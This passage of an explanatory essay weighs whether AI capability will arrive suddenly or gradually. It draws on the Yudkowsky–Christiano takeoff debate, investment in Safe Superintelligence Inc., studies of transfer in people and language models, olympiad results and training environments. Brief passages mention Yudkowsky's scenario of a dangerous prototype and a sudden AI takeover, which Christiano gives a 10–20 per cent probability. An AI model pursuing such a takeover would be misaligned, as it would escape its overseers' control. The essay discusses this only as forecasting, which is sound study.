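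Yudkowsky could say that AI will get past its weak early stage much faster than aircraft did. The Wright brothers had to redesign their machine and learn to control it, but the owner of a working artificial brain can make it a hundred times larger by adding chips. Perhaps the larger brain could then improve its own design.

Christiano answered that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month. That earlier system would have existed years before, so it would have taken off first. This argument works if self-improvement is gradually slower in weaker systems. If self-improvement behaves like the reactor, weaker systems could not have taken off however long they ran, because their improvements would have dwindled and stopped. Comparisons with aircraft and reactors can't show which is true of AI, and neither man had a measurement that could.

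### What if investors overlook the missing piece?

Christiano's argument depends on investors finding the right idea early. Yudkowsky doubts that they will. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea that the world contains many "secrets", things that people could find out but that hardly anyone yet knows. The path to powerful AI might be one of them. Somebody might then spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million, even in an AI industry worth trillions, because the rest of the industry was spending on something slightly different.

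His example was a system that doesn't work until someone tells its developers about one technique, such as batch normalisation, which makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he didn't think it happens to the best projects in a field, because they have already tried the easy improvements.

A reader of their exchange thought that if a small team made a great leap with a new technique, Christiano could always say afterwards that few people had been working on that technique, so the leap fit his model. The reader asked why we should count only the people working on that technique and not the huge number working on software as a whole.

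Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and needs a lot of work to catch up. He said that nobody notices this in a small field until the new approach pulls ahead, but in a large field people invest seriously while it is still behind. Observers can then track the progress of both approaches, and they usually have plenty of data before the new one overtakes the old. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples.

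Another reader suggested looking at the average return on all start-ups, including the failures. If outsiders often found enormously valuable ideas that everyone else had missed, start-ups as a group should earn far more than other investments. Returns of 100 per cent a year against 5 per cent elsewhere would count against Christiano's view, while 10 per cent would look like ordinary compensation for risk. This is a sensible test of whether investors overlook things in general, but a poor way to detect a single overlooked idea, which would hardly move the average until it had already changed the world.

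In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo doubted that developers would pursue every simple and powerful change, but Christiano's argument requires only that they find each important idea while its value is still modest.

### Could regulation keep weaker systems from being useful?

Yudkowsky's complaint about bureaucracy applies to this argument too. He said that the modern economy rewards only ideas clever enough to get around the authorities, and his example was digital money. E-gold, an early online currency, ran into legal trouble, so a version that was 10 per cent better would have been no use to anybody. Getting around the authorities took a new invention, Bitcoin. If AI is like that, a series of better and better systems could exist without earning much.

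Christiano answered by listing things AI could help people make, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that all would. He also thought AI could earn a few hundred billion dollars a year just by taking over money that companies already spend on technology research.

He did accept one form of the objection. If people can't or won't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to how good the AI is, and then one day become willing, he thinks progress could be very abrupt.

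The objection also seems weakest in the industry that matters most here. Nobody needs a licence to use a coding assistant, and Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product like this. When the American government intervened in 2026, it targeted the strongest systems. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the government's request, and released it publicly about two weeks later. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because they could attack computer systems. Restrictions like these delay the best system but leave earlier, weaker ones on sale.

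### Laboratories that played games first

Developers have sometimes spent years building systems that nobody wanted to buy. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, became famous for a program that learned Atari games and for AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. DeepMind lost more than £400 million a year in 2018 and 2019, and nearly all its revenue came from other companies in the same group. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that relied on donors, and it put much of its early effort into games such as Dota 2. It launched its first commercial product, paid access to GPT-3, in 2020.

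A rich owner or patient donors can free a laboratory from the need to sell, so developers don't always try to make useful systems. Some of these laboratories chose to work on games, partly because a game gives a clear score and unlimited practice. They hoped that methods that worked on games would carry over to more valuable problems.

To some extent they did. OpenAI trained its Dota players with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, and later used the same algorithm to make language models follow instructions. That was a general advance in the field's methods, and it doesn't show that the Dota system was a Learner. Nobody fixed that system's record-keeping and then used it for accounting. The models OpenAI eventually sold had learned from text, and customers could use them within months of their training.

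AlphaGo surprised many people, and Yudkowsky cites it as a jump. Christiano attributes the jump to increased effort. One programmer had written most of Zen, a leading earlier Go program, while AlphaGo came from a large laboratory with far more people and computers. He estimates that the jump amounted to a few years of progress and says no one could repeat it in an industry that has already spent trillions.

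### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

The clearest current exception to Christiano's claim about developers is Safe Superintelligence Inc., which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started with two colleagues in June 2024. Its website announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" (Fortune, 2025). It would not sell chatbots or coding tools along the way. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) says that the company was valued at $32 billion in 2025 with no revenue, product or published research.

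This is quite close to UberTool, the imaginary company whose secretive plan Hanson thought a venture capitalist would hardly believe. Real venture capitalists have now funded something similar. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the money raised at $7 billion, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts it at about $8 billion.

The investors' decision could be reasonable. A 2 per cent chance of a company worth $1.6 trillion is worth $32 billion, before allowing for the wait. Investors seeking profit can fund a system with no present use if they believe strongly enough in its eventual use. This weakens Christiano's first claim. It also weakens Yudkowsky's suggestion that investors will fail to recognise an unusual route, at least when someone with Sutskever's reputation proposes it.

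Sutskever has become less firm about the plan. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still liked being out of the daily competition for customers. But he said SSI might change course because the work could take a long time and because he saw value in having powerful AI out in the world where people can see what it does. FutureSearch notes that he also said even a "straight shot" at superintelligence would involve gradual release.

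In the same interview he compared the system he envisioned to a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows very little and is eager to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. This is roughly Learner, except that Sutskever expects it to be employable. It would do some of its learning on the job, so even his plan includes a period when the system is only partly useful.

SSI's public position hardly changed in 2026. *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) repeats the line about one goal and one product. NVIDIA invested in SSI after a rare look at its research, and the deal will give SSI about ten times as much computing power. Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

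In August one investor said SSI planned to release its first model that month, and Globes reported that the company's backers were pressing for progress towards a product. No model appeared, and FutureSearch then cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything before 2027 from 38 to 8 per cent.

SSI therefore shows that investors will fund a laboratory that goes more than two years without trying to sell anything. It isn't yet evidence that a system can be very intelligent but of little use, because hardly anyone outside the company knows what it has built. SSI might have a system that learns remarkably well, a modest model that would compare poorly with others, or something customers would pay for today. Nvidia's investment suggests that the research impressed one well-informed investor, but Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will now use.

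Laboratories that depend on sales have less freedom. If OpenAI or Anthropic trained a model that was excellent at card games but very poor at office work, customers would go elsewhere within weeks, leaving less money for the next model. These companies do fund speculative research, but with income from products. Their dependence on sales pushes them towards Ledger, or towards a Learner that can already keep a reliable record.

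### Useful but not released

A system may earn no revenue because it can't do anything worth paying for, or because its owner hasn't put it on sale. The two cases look the same from outside, but only the first would support the idea that intelligence comes before usefulness.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. If a fair share of the results are correct and new, the model was doing work useful to mathematicians before anyone could buy access to it.

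Developers also use new models themselves. The Center for AI Safety notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it reported a 16.2-point gain over GPT-5.5 on its own index of how much a model can help build its successors. The company may benefit from this help for months before the model earns anything from customers. Sales would then understate the model's usefulness, especially for work that could speed up AI development.

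Secrecy makes progress look more sudden than it is, as Christiano himself pointed out. He thought that when something now seems to appear suddenly, it is usually because a large private project has been working on it quietly for a while. The project's staff see the gradual improvement that outsiders miss.

The size of a leap depends on how fast the hidden work went. Suppose each monthly update of Ledger saves the plumbing firm another half-hour of checking. The maker then stops releasing updates for a year but keeps improving the program at the same rate. The next version will save six more hours at once. The plumbers will be surprised, but extending the old trend would have predicted it, so this isn't a jump in the sense used here. Ledger would land far above the trend only if the maker had improved it much faster in secret than it ever did in public.

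Developers might build a system that is intelligent but not yet useful if it was speeding up its own development before release. Yudkowsky expects powerful AI to appear first as a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale, because turning a prototype into a product takes so long. The prototype could already be useful under his forecast, which requires only that it become dangerous before it becomes a product. The unreleased models of 2026 make such a gap easier to imagine. Still, the gaps that outsiders can measure have been short. The public got GPT-5.6 about two weeks after the trusted partners did, although OpenAI's staff must have had it even earlier.

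### When the incentive argument works

Christiano's argument is strong when developers can see what a better system would be worth. Gun makers will spend heavily to reach 500 metres a second if they know buyers care about that speed. But if nobody realised that Learner lacked only a reliable record of what it had posted, nobody would invest in adding one, and Learner's value could jump when someone happened to add it.

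It also helps if developers can make progress in small steps that each bring some of the benefit. An aeroplane that flies 10 kilometres is worth something to people who would like to fly 40. But 99 per cent of the uranium needed for a chain reaction costs 99 per cent as much as the full amount and produces almost none of the heat. If general intelligence is like the chain reaction, even greedy, well-informed developers will have nothing to sell until they finish.

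Competition matters too, because a single company might keep its improvements to itself, or might suddenly multiply its spending. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if people had spent $100 billion on AI research in total and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. He put the probability of the sort of sudden takeover Yudkowsky imagines at 10 to 20 per cent, so he isn't certain these conditions will hold.

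Language model developers in 2026 probably wouldn't, because customers tell them what they would pay for, several companies sell similar products, and a somewhat better model usually finds buyers. This argument is much weaker for the brain-like learner Byrnes expects, or for whatever SSI is building, because far fewer people are working on such systems and outsiders can't tell what a half-finished one would be worth.

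## Does ability gained on some tasks carry over to others?

DeepMind and OpenAI hoped that methods that worked on games would work on more valuable problems. The general-first view makes the stronger assumption that training a system on some tasks improves that same system's performance on others, which is called *transfer*. If transfer is wide, a system can gain ability on tasks nobody pays for and later use it on paid work such as payroll. If it is narrow, developers have to train every useful skill directly. Ngo's two approaches to AI differ mainly in how much they depend on transfer.

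Even slight transfer between jobs can greatly reduce the cost of teaching a system many of them. Suppose developers want to teach a system 1,000 jobs, and each would cost $1 million without transfer, or $1 billion in total. If each job the system learns makes the next one 0.1 per cent cheaper to teach, the total falls to about $630 million, and the last job still costs about $370,000. If the saving is 1 per cent, the total is just under $100 million, and each of the last 300 jobs costs less than $1,000. An experimenter who trained a system on one job and tested it on another could easily miss a saving of either size.

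### Skills in people mostly stay where they are

In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published experiments on whether people who improve at one task also improve at others. In one, participants guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. After a thousand or more guesses, they were much better. They also guessed the areas of other shapes before and after this practice. They usually improved less on those, and some people didn't improve at all.

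Accuracy could differ even between neighbouring sizes. One participant's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41, but only 3.1 for an area of 42. Thorndike and Woodworth calculated that chance could not plausibly explain such unevenness in four of the six series they examined. They concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two share "identical elements". For example, someone who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can use that memory to judge whether a triangle is about as big.

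They also pointed out that they had measured only how well people did after training, not how quickly people could then improve at something else. A person who had practised on rectangles might start out no better at triangles but improve at them faster. That kind of benefit matters most for the general-first view.

Later psychologists distinguished *near transfer*, between closely related subjects, from *far transfer*, between subjects with little in common. In an example from Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, studying algebra to get better at geometry would be near transfer, and studying it to get better at Chinese would be far transfer. Sellers of brain-training programmes promise far transfer, and people have made similar claims for chess and music lessons.

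*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues) pooled 14 meta-analyses covering almost 22,000 participants. The average far-transfer effect, meaning the gain on tasks unlike those trained, was 0.12 standard deviations, or just under two points on an IQ scale. It fell to zero when the researchers corrected for the tendency to publish positive results and counted only experiments in which the comparison group had also done an engaging activity. Near transfer, the gain on similar tasks, remained. For example, people who trained their working memory got better at other memory tests. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) had already found that effects were smaller in better experiments.

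*Near and far transfer* reanalyses the data on music lessons and finds a significant effect rather than zero. It argues that the original analysis left out near-transfer results for the music groups but kept them for the comparison groups.

Schooling seems to raise scores on intelligence tests. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* cites a meta-analysis of more than 600,000 people that found a gain of roughly one to five IQ points per extra year. According to *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, the gain was 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier but only 1.20 for a year of higher education, and even 1.20 may be too high. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory and the ability to solve unfamiliar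 problems, as well as knowledge.

It is less clear that school improves one general ability. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a Norwegian reform that kept pupils in school longer and led to a gain of about 3.7 IQ points per extra year. Its own analysis of Scottish test records linked education to gains in particular skills, not in general ability.

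Poor transfer between tasks does not prove the task-by-task view, because people are the standard example of general intelligence and their skills also transfer badly. A chess master who takes up bookkeeping starts about where any other beginner does, then learns it in months because the human brain is already good at learning. This can happen even if practising chess did not improve the brain's ability to learn.

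An AI system starts as random numbers, so its training has to produce both the learner and the skills. Pretraining is therefore more like human evolution and childhood than like an adult's chess lessons. I expect the brain-training results to be a better guide to what happens when developers train a finished model further on one job than to pretraining.

### What a model picks up by predicting text

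Pretraining is the main case of background gain. A model does well at it by giving a high probability to the fragment of text that comes next, and its penalty is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is that probability. Suppose an invoice reads "12 taps at $8 each, total $" and the next fragment is "96". A model that can only tell that a price is coming might give "96" a probability of 1 in 500, for a penalty of about 9 bits, while one that can multiply might give it 0.9, for a penalty of 0.15 bits.

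The model could also remove the penalty by memorising the invoice, but the training text contains a vast number of sums that appear only once, and the model has limited room to store them. Even a rough method of multiplying reduces the total penalty more than a list of answers would. Training therefore pushes the model towards learning arithmetic, even if nobody set that as a goal.

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) was the first widely noticed example of this carry-over. After training on about eight million web pages, it could answer questions about a passage at least as well as three of four older systems, without the 127,000 training examples those systems had used. It could also translate French into English, though badly. OpenAI had tried to filter out non-English pages, which left only about 10 megabytes of French in the training data.

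GPT-3, released a year later, was more than a hundred times larger. With a few examples in its prompt, it got almost all two-digit additions right, about 80 per cent of three-digit additions and about 10 per cent of five-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorised most of its answers. But a system that had fully learned how to add wouldn't have got most five-digit additions wrong.

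Later studies support something between memorising and understanding. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models did arithmetic much better when the numbers were common in their training text. Accuracy was sometimes more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024) traced which of five million training documents had most influenced two models' answers. These documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but usually not to mathematical ones. For mathematical questions, they showed how to do that kind of problem, and the same documents influenced many different questions.

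A model can learn a procedure from examples and apply it to new numbers. This is a real form of transfer, but it still requires text that demonstrates the procedure. Learner could presumably pick up double-entry bookkeeping this way, because thousands of people have explained it online, but hardly anyone has written down how a particular plumber deals with a missing receipt.

Training on one subject can also improve a model's ability in another, though by much less than in the subject it was trained on. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) trained models on text with and without computer code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent in relative terms, and performance on code itself about twelvefold. Because the researchers changed the training mixture deliberately, their experiment provides evidence of transfer that correlated test scores can't.

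### Does training in mathematics help with anything else?

Developers now follow pretraining with a lot of reinforcement learning, much of it on mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that many had not improved elsewhere. Because the models' training methods differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment.

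The researchers trained copies of one *base model*, a model that has had only pretraining, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Some copies learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. Another tried the problems itself and received a reward when its final answer was right. Each figure below is the average of four tests.

| Average score, per cent | Base model | After imitating worked solutions | After reinforcement learning |
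|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (conversation, following instructions and so on) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the second score in the last column, but the four results behind it average 51.0.)

Both methods taught the model mathematics, but imitation badly damaged its other abilities. On a test of whether a model makes things up, the score of the copy that imitated solutions fell from 35.7 to 2.3 per cent, while the reinforcement-learning copy's score rose to 40.7. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much less than imitation did. This is probably because reinforcement learning trained the model on its own attempts, whereas imitation trained it to write like another model.

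The gain in "other reasoning" may overstate how much ability carried over. More than half of it comes from one planning test, where the base model scored 10.7 per cent, the reinforcement-learning copy 65.4 and the imitating copy 68.6. Base models are often bad at giving answers in the form a test requires, so both copies may mainly have learned to do that. Without the planning test, the reinforcement-learning gain falls from about 21 points to about 10.

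Ten points is still a substantial gain for training that included no science or code. The trained copy rose from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent on programming problems and from 42.6 to 57.7 on hard science questions. It gained only 2.6 points on the medical questions, which depend more on knowledge. This pattern fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory that training carries over between tasks that share elements. Mathematics, physics and programming all require long chains of steps, and a system that learns to check its steps in one of them can do so in the others.

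### New ability, or better access to old ability?

A model can improve just by doing more reliably what it could already do occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning does more than this. They let each model attempt a problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on one attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of solving the problem within *k* attempts.

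Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set. After reinforcement learning, it has an 80 per cent chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 2 per cent of the problems and the trained model solves 40 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves over 99 per cent and the trained model solves only 50 per cent.

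Yue and colleagues found milder versions of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. Trained models solved more problems than base models when both had one or a few attempts, but base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a large base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. The trained model's solutions were also quite likely outputs for the base model, according to the probabilities it assigned them.

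*Distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast raised the success rate at every number of attempts, so the model did seem to gain new ability. Together with Huan and colleagues' results, this suggests that imitation can add new abilities but may harm existing ones.

Several groups have disputed the conclusion. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) argued that base models often reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, trained models stayed ahead of base models even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked for this by hand. They looked at the 25 hardest problems the base model had solved in a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. But they could check only a handful of problems from a harder competition.

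Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a small model for much longer, on 136,000 problems that included logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the base model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. In a study with artificial problems, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) found that reinforcement learning added new ability when the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. They also found that this required at least a little relevant material in pretraining. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise claims that a model can exceed its base model's abilities if developers present the training problems in a suitable order.

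These results are compatible, because Yue and colleagues limited their claim to the methods of the time and left open whether more training would change the result. Short training on familiar kinds of problem mostly makes a model reliable at what it can already do, and longer training on well-chosen problems can probably add to its abilities.

The plumbing firm mainly needs reliability. A system that gets the month's books right once in 50 attempts is useless to the firm, because somebody would have to check all 50 to find the correct one. Reinforcement learning that raised this to 49 in 50 would make the system good enough to sell, even if Yue and colleagues would say the system had learned nothing new. A programmer with automatic tests could get some use out of the unreliable version, because the tests would identify the correct attempts.

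If reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, that is good evidence of background gain, because the base model had those abilities before they were of much use to anyone. But drawing out one ability doesn't necessarily draw out the others. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, mathematics training considerably improved performance on science and code but hardly improved performance on medicine.

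### AlphaGo Zero

An older debate about generality concerns how systems learn. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without the human expert games that earlier versions of AlphaGo had trained on. It surpassed the best human players after three days and became the strongest version up to that time.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero counted against Hanson. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he recalled that Hanson had expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge of each field and on special parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries, and played better as a result. Its design was also simpler, with one neural network instead of two. Yudkowsky admitted that it wasn't a general AI, but he thought even narrow AI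 should not look like this if progress had to be slow and specific to each field. He added that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that far outperform people, such as methods for sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most software still solves problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of any system that could do most jobs in the economy. He therefore thought that finding one more good tool was little evidence of how many such a system would need.

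Both men had a point, but about different kinds of generality. DeepMind's method did generalize across board games. Two months later its successor, AlphaZero, used nearly the same procedure to master chess and the Japanese game shogi. But DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so skill at Go did not carry over to chess, much as Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted.

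Go also lacks most of what makes bookkeeping hard. Its rules are fixed, and a program can play millions of games against itself at no risk. Nobody can simulate millions of realistic plumbing firms from a short set of rules. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and said Hanson's side would then have to assume that the real world contains a great many facts that even a very fast learner could not absorb quickly. He said people should watch for evidence against that assumption.

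One reader suggested that a better test would be whether AI systems keep getting more capable over the years without getting more complicated. Hanson agreed that this would be relevant evidence. Large language models partly pass this test. The same basic network design now handles law, code and French, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to hand-built parts for each field. But these models learn almost entirely from human writing, so they rely on the accumulated human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero discarded, though in a different form.

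### General and purpose-built systems at the olympiads

If ability transfers well, a general model should eventually do as well as a system built for one contest. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the two on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school pupils.

OpenAI made the purpose-built system, o1-ioi, by giving its general reasoning model, o1, extra reinforcement learning on programming and a hand-made contest strategy. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs, ran them on its own test inputs, grouped those that gave identical outputs, and ranked the groups. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points, which put it around the middle of the human contestants. Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156, so the strategy added nearly 60 points.

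OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without the hand-made strategy. o3 wrote about a thousand programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. During training, it had developed its own checking method. It would write a slow but simple program for the same problem and compare the answers with those of its fast one.

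The comparison isn't fair, because o3 had far more reinforcement learning and more recent training data, and programming was surely a large part of both. Its better result is therefore weak evidence about transfer from other subjects. The result does show that a general procedure can produce, on its own, a strategy that engineers had been writing by hand.

On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1 had a rating of 1,673. Specialising it with extra training and the hand-made strategy raised its rating by 541 points, to 2,214. The newer o3 reached 2,724 without either, 1,051 points above the original o1. Specialising helped at any given moment, but the benefit did not last. In 2025 OpenAI entered the next informatics olympiad with a group of general models, none of which it had trained for the event, and scored high enough for gold.

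Progress on the mathematics olympiad followed a similar course. In 2024 DeepMind used two specialised systems on the problems. AlphaProof wrote computer-checkable proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People had to translate the problems for the systems, and one solution took three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold.

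A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental general model from OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35, enough for gold. Both read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI said it hadn't used a method specific to the task. Google had prepared its model for olympiad problems by giving it a collection of good solutions and some general advice.

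Specialist systems hadn't fallen behind, though. Harmonic's system Aristotle, which writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems in 2025. General models have come to use Lean too, as many of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 show.

### AlphaFold and the limits of reading

Predicting the shape of a protein is harder for the general-first view to explain. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it does. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

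AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 known protein structures, and its designers also built a lot of knowledge into it. For example, it compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change at one has to fit the other. A language model could learn this principle by reading every biology textbook and still be unable to work out where thousands of atoms go.

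Specialist systems still matter. Newer systems for this kind of work are also specialists, including Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025. A general model that needs a protein's shape will normally run one of these programs, as a biologist would. This arrangement is close to the collection of services Drexler described.

Ability also transfers between tasks within protein biology. In 2022 Meta released ESMFold, built on a model that had learned to fill in missing amino acids in millions of protein chains. That model's training data included no protein shapes, but it learned enough about them for ESMFold to predict a protein's shape without comparing the protein with related ones. ESMFold was much faster than AlphaFold 2 and generally somewhat less accurate. GPT-3 similarly learned some arithmetic by predicting text.

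AlphaFold therefore counts against the idea that one model will soon do everything best, but hardly against general intelligence, because people can't work out protein structures in their heads either. A fairer test of Learner would be to give it the 170,000 structures and see how much help it needed to build something like AlphaFold.

### A training environment for every job

The dispute is now about the *training environments* that AI companies are buying for reinforcement learning. Each one is a simulated workplace with a task and an automatic score. One for bookkeeping might contain a copy of an accounting program, a month of invented invoices and a checker that compares the finished books with the correct ones. An industry now builds these environments for the big laboratories, covering work such as web browsing, spreadsheets and customer service.

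Dwarkesh Patel takes this as a sign that the models are poor learners. In a December 2025 essay, he argued that training models in advance on each piece of software is pointless if they will soon be able to learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. People don't need to practice using every program they might one day need. He described a biologist whose work included examining slides for a certain type of cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a standard problem for deep learning. Patel thought that missed the point, because an employee is valuable when nobody has to build a training procedure for each small part of the job.

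One reply is that companies need to train only an AI researcher this way, and it will then solve the problem of learning. Patel found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that human researchers had failed to solve for decades. A better reply is that a developer might build an environment for a common accounting program even if its model were an excellent learner, because it can train one model, copy the result to a million firms and spread the cost across them. The purchases are stronger evidence for Patel's view when the skill is rare or specific to one company.

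In his interview with Patel a month earlier, Sutskever made the related complaint that today's models generalise dramatically worse than people. A model may do brilliantly on a hard programming test, but when a user asks it to fix a bug, it may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared such a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said he would expect a better career for a student who practised for 100 hours and did nearly as well. He suspected that companies choose training environments with the public tests in mind, which would raise scores without making the models much more useful.

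Both men were describing the models of late 2025. Scores on unfamiliar games such as those in ARC-AGI-3 have since risen a great deal, though by then developers knew what kind of game to expect.

Mechanize, a start-up that sells training environments, expects task-by-task training to produce general ability. In a 2025 essay, it compared reinforcement learning with language models before GPT-3, when developers usually fine-tuned a model for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks without fine-tuning because it had learned from a large and varied body of text. Mechanize thinks reinforcement learning hasn't made a similar advance because its training sets are still tiny. It estimated that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had practised on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. Mechanize suggested that about 10,000 years'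 worth of varied tasks might be needed. It proposed getting many of them by having models rebuild existing software from a description and checking the results against the original program.

Mechanize has an obvious interest in this forecast, but history partly supports it. Researchers who fine-tuned a model for each language task in 2018 could also have said that their models were poor learners, and that was true until pretraining grew. The forecast is weakest on the supply of training material. GPT-3's training text already existed and cost little to collect, but people have to build and check every environment. Software can check other software, but it can't easily determine whether a plumber's customer was satisfied with the response to a complaint.

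The reinforcement-learning studies partly support both sides. Training on mathematics improved programming and science, as Mechanize would hope. But it helped most with work that resembles mathematics, and the models probably had some of the ability from pretraining. We can't tell from either result what would happen with 10,000 years of varied practice.

A laboratory could test whether ability carries over between occupations by extending the design that Huan and colleagues used. It could train one copy of a model on environments for ten occupations and another on environments for a hundred, then measure how much further training each copy needs to do payroll reliably. If the second copy needs almost as much as the first, Patel is right about what the laboratories are buying. If it needs only a small fraction, then training on each environment has reduced the training needed for the next,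 and models could learn the last few hundred jobs quickly.

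## How could steady gains in ability make a system suddenly useful?

A plumbing firm that pays for bookkeeping wants finished books, and finishing them depends on getting many small things all right. A system can therefore quickly become more useful even while its skills improve slowly. This can happen as easily to a system built task by task, like Ledger, as to one that learns quickly.

### A hundred steps without a mistake

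Suppose closing the month's books takes 100 steps, and any mistake spoils the result. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 100 right with probability *p*^100.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting 100 right | Longest job it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 97 per cent | 5 per cent | 23 steps |
| 99 per cent | 37 per cent | 69 steps |
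| 99.9 per cent | 90 per cent | 693 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can hide progress. A system that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy on each step gains less than one point on a test of single steps, but can do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The researchers also tested real models on a long task that was deliberately simple, requiring no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of words with a number for each, and had to keep a running total as the researchers named one word after another. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that had to answer without reasoning first, was almost perfect on the first word, but most of its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns. Mistakes also led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns,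 the models did worse on later ones, and making the models larger did not help. Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

In real work, somebody can often catch a mistake before it spreads. If Ledger gets 97 per cent of steps right and a routine catches and fixes nine out of ten errors, the effective rate is 99.7 per cent. The chance of a month with no uncorrected errors rises from 5 to 74 per cent. The routine might only compare Ledger's balance with the bank's after every entry.

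A system doesn't need general intelligence to become useful this way, since training on only invoices could make it more reliable at each step of processing them. But if one improvement, such as learning to check its own work, makes it more reliable at every kind of step, it could become able to do many jobs at about the same time.

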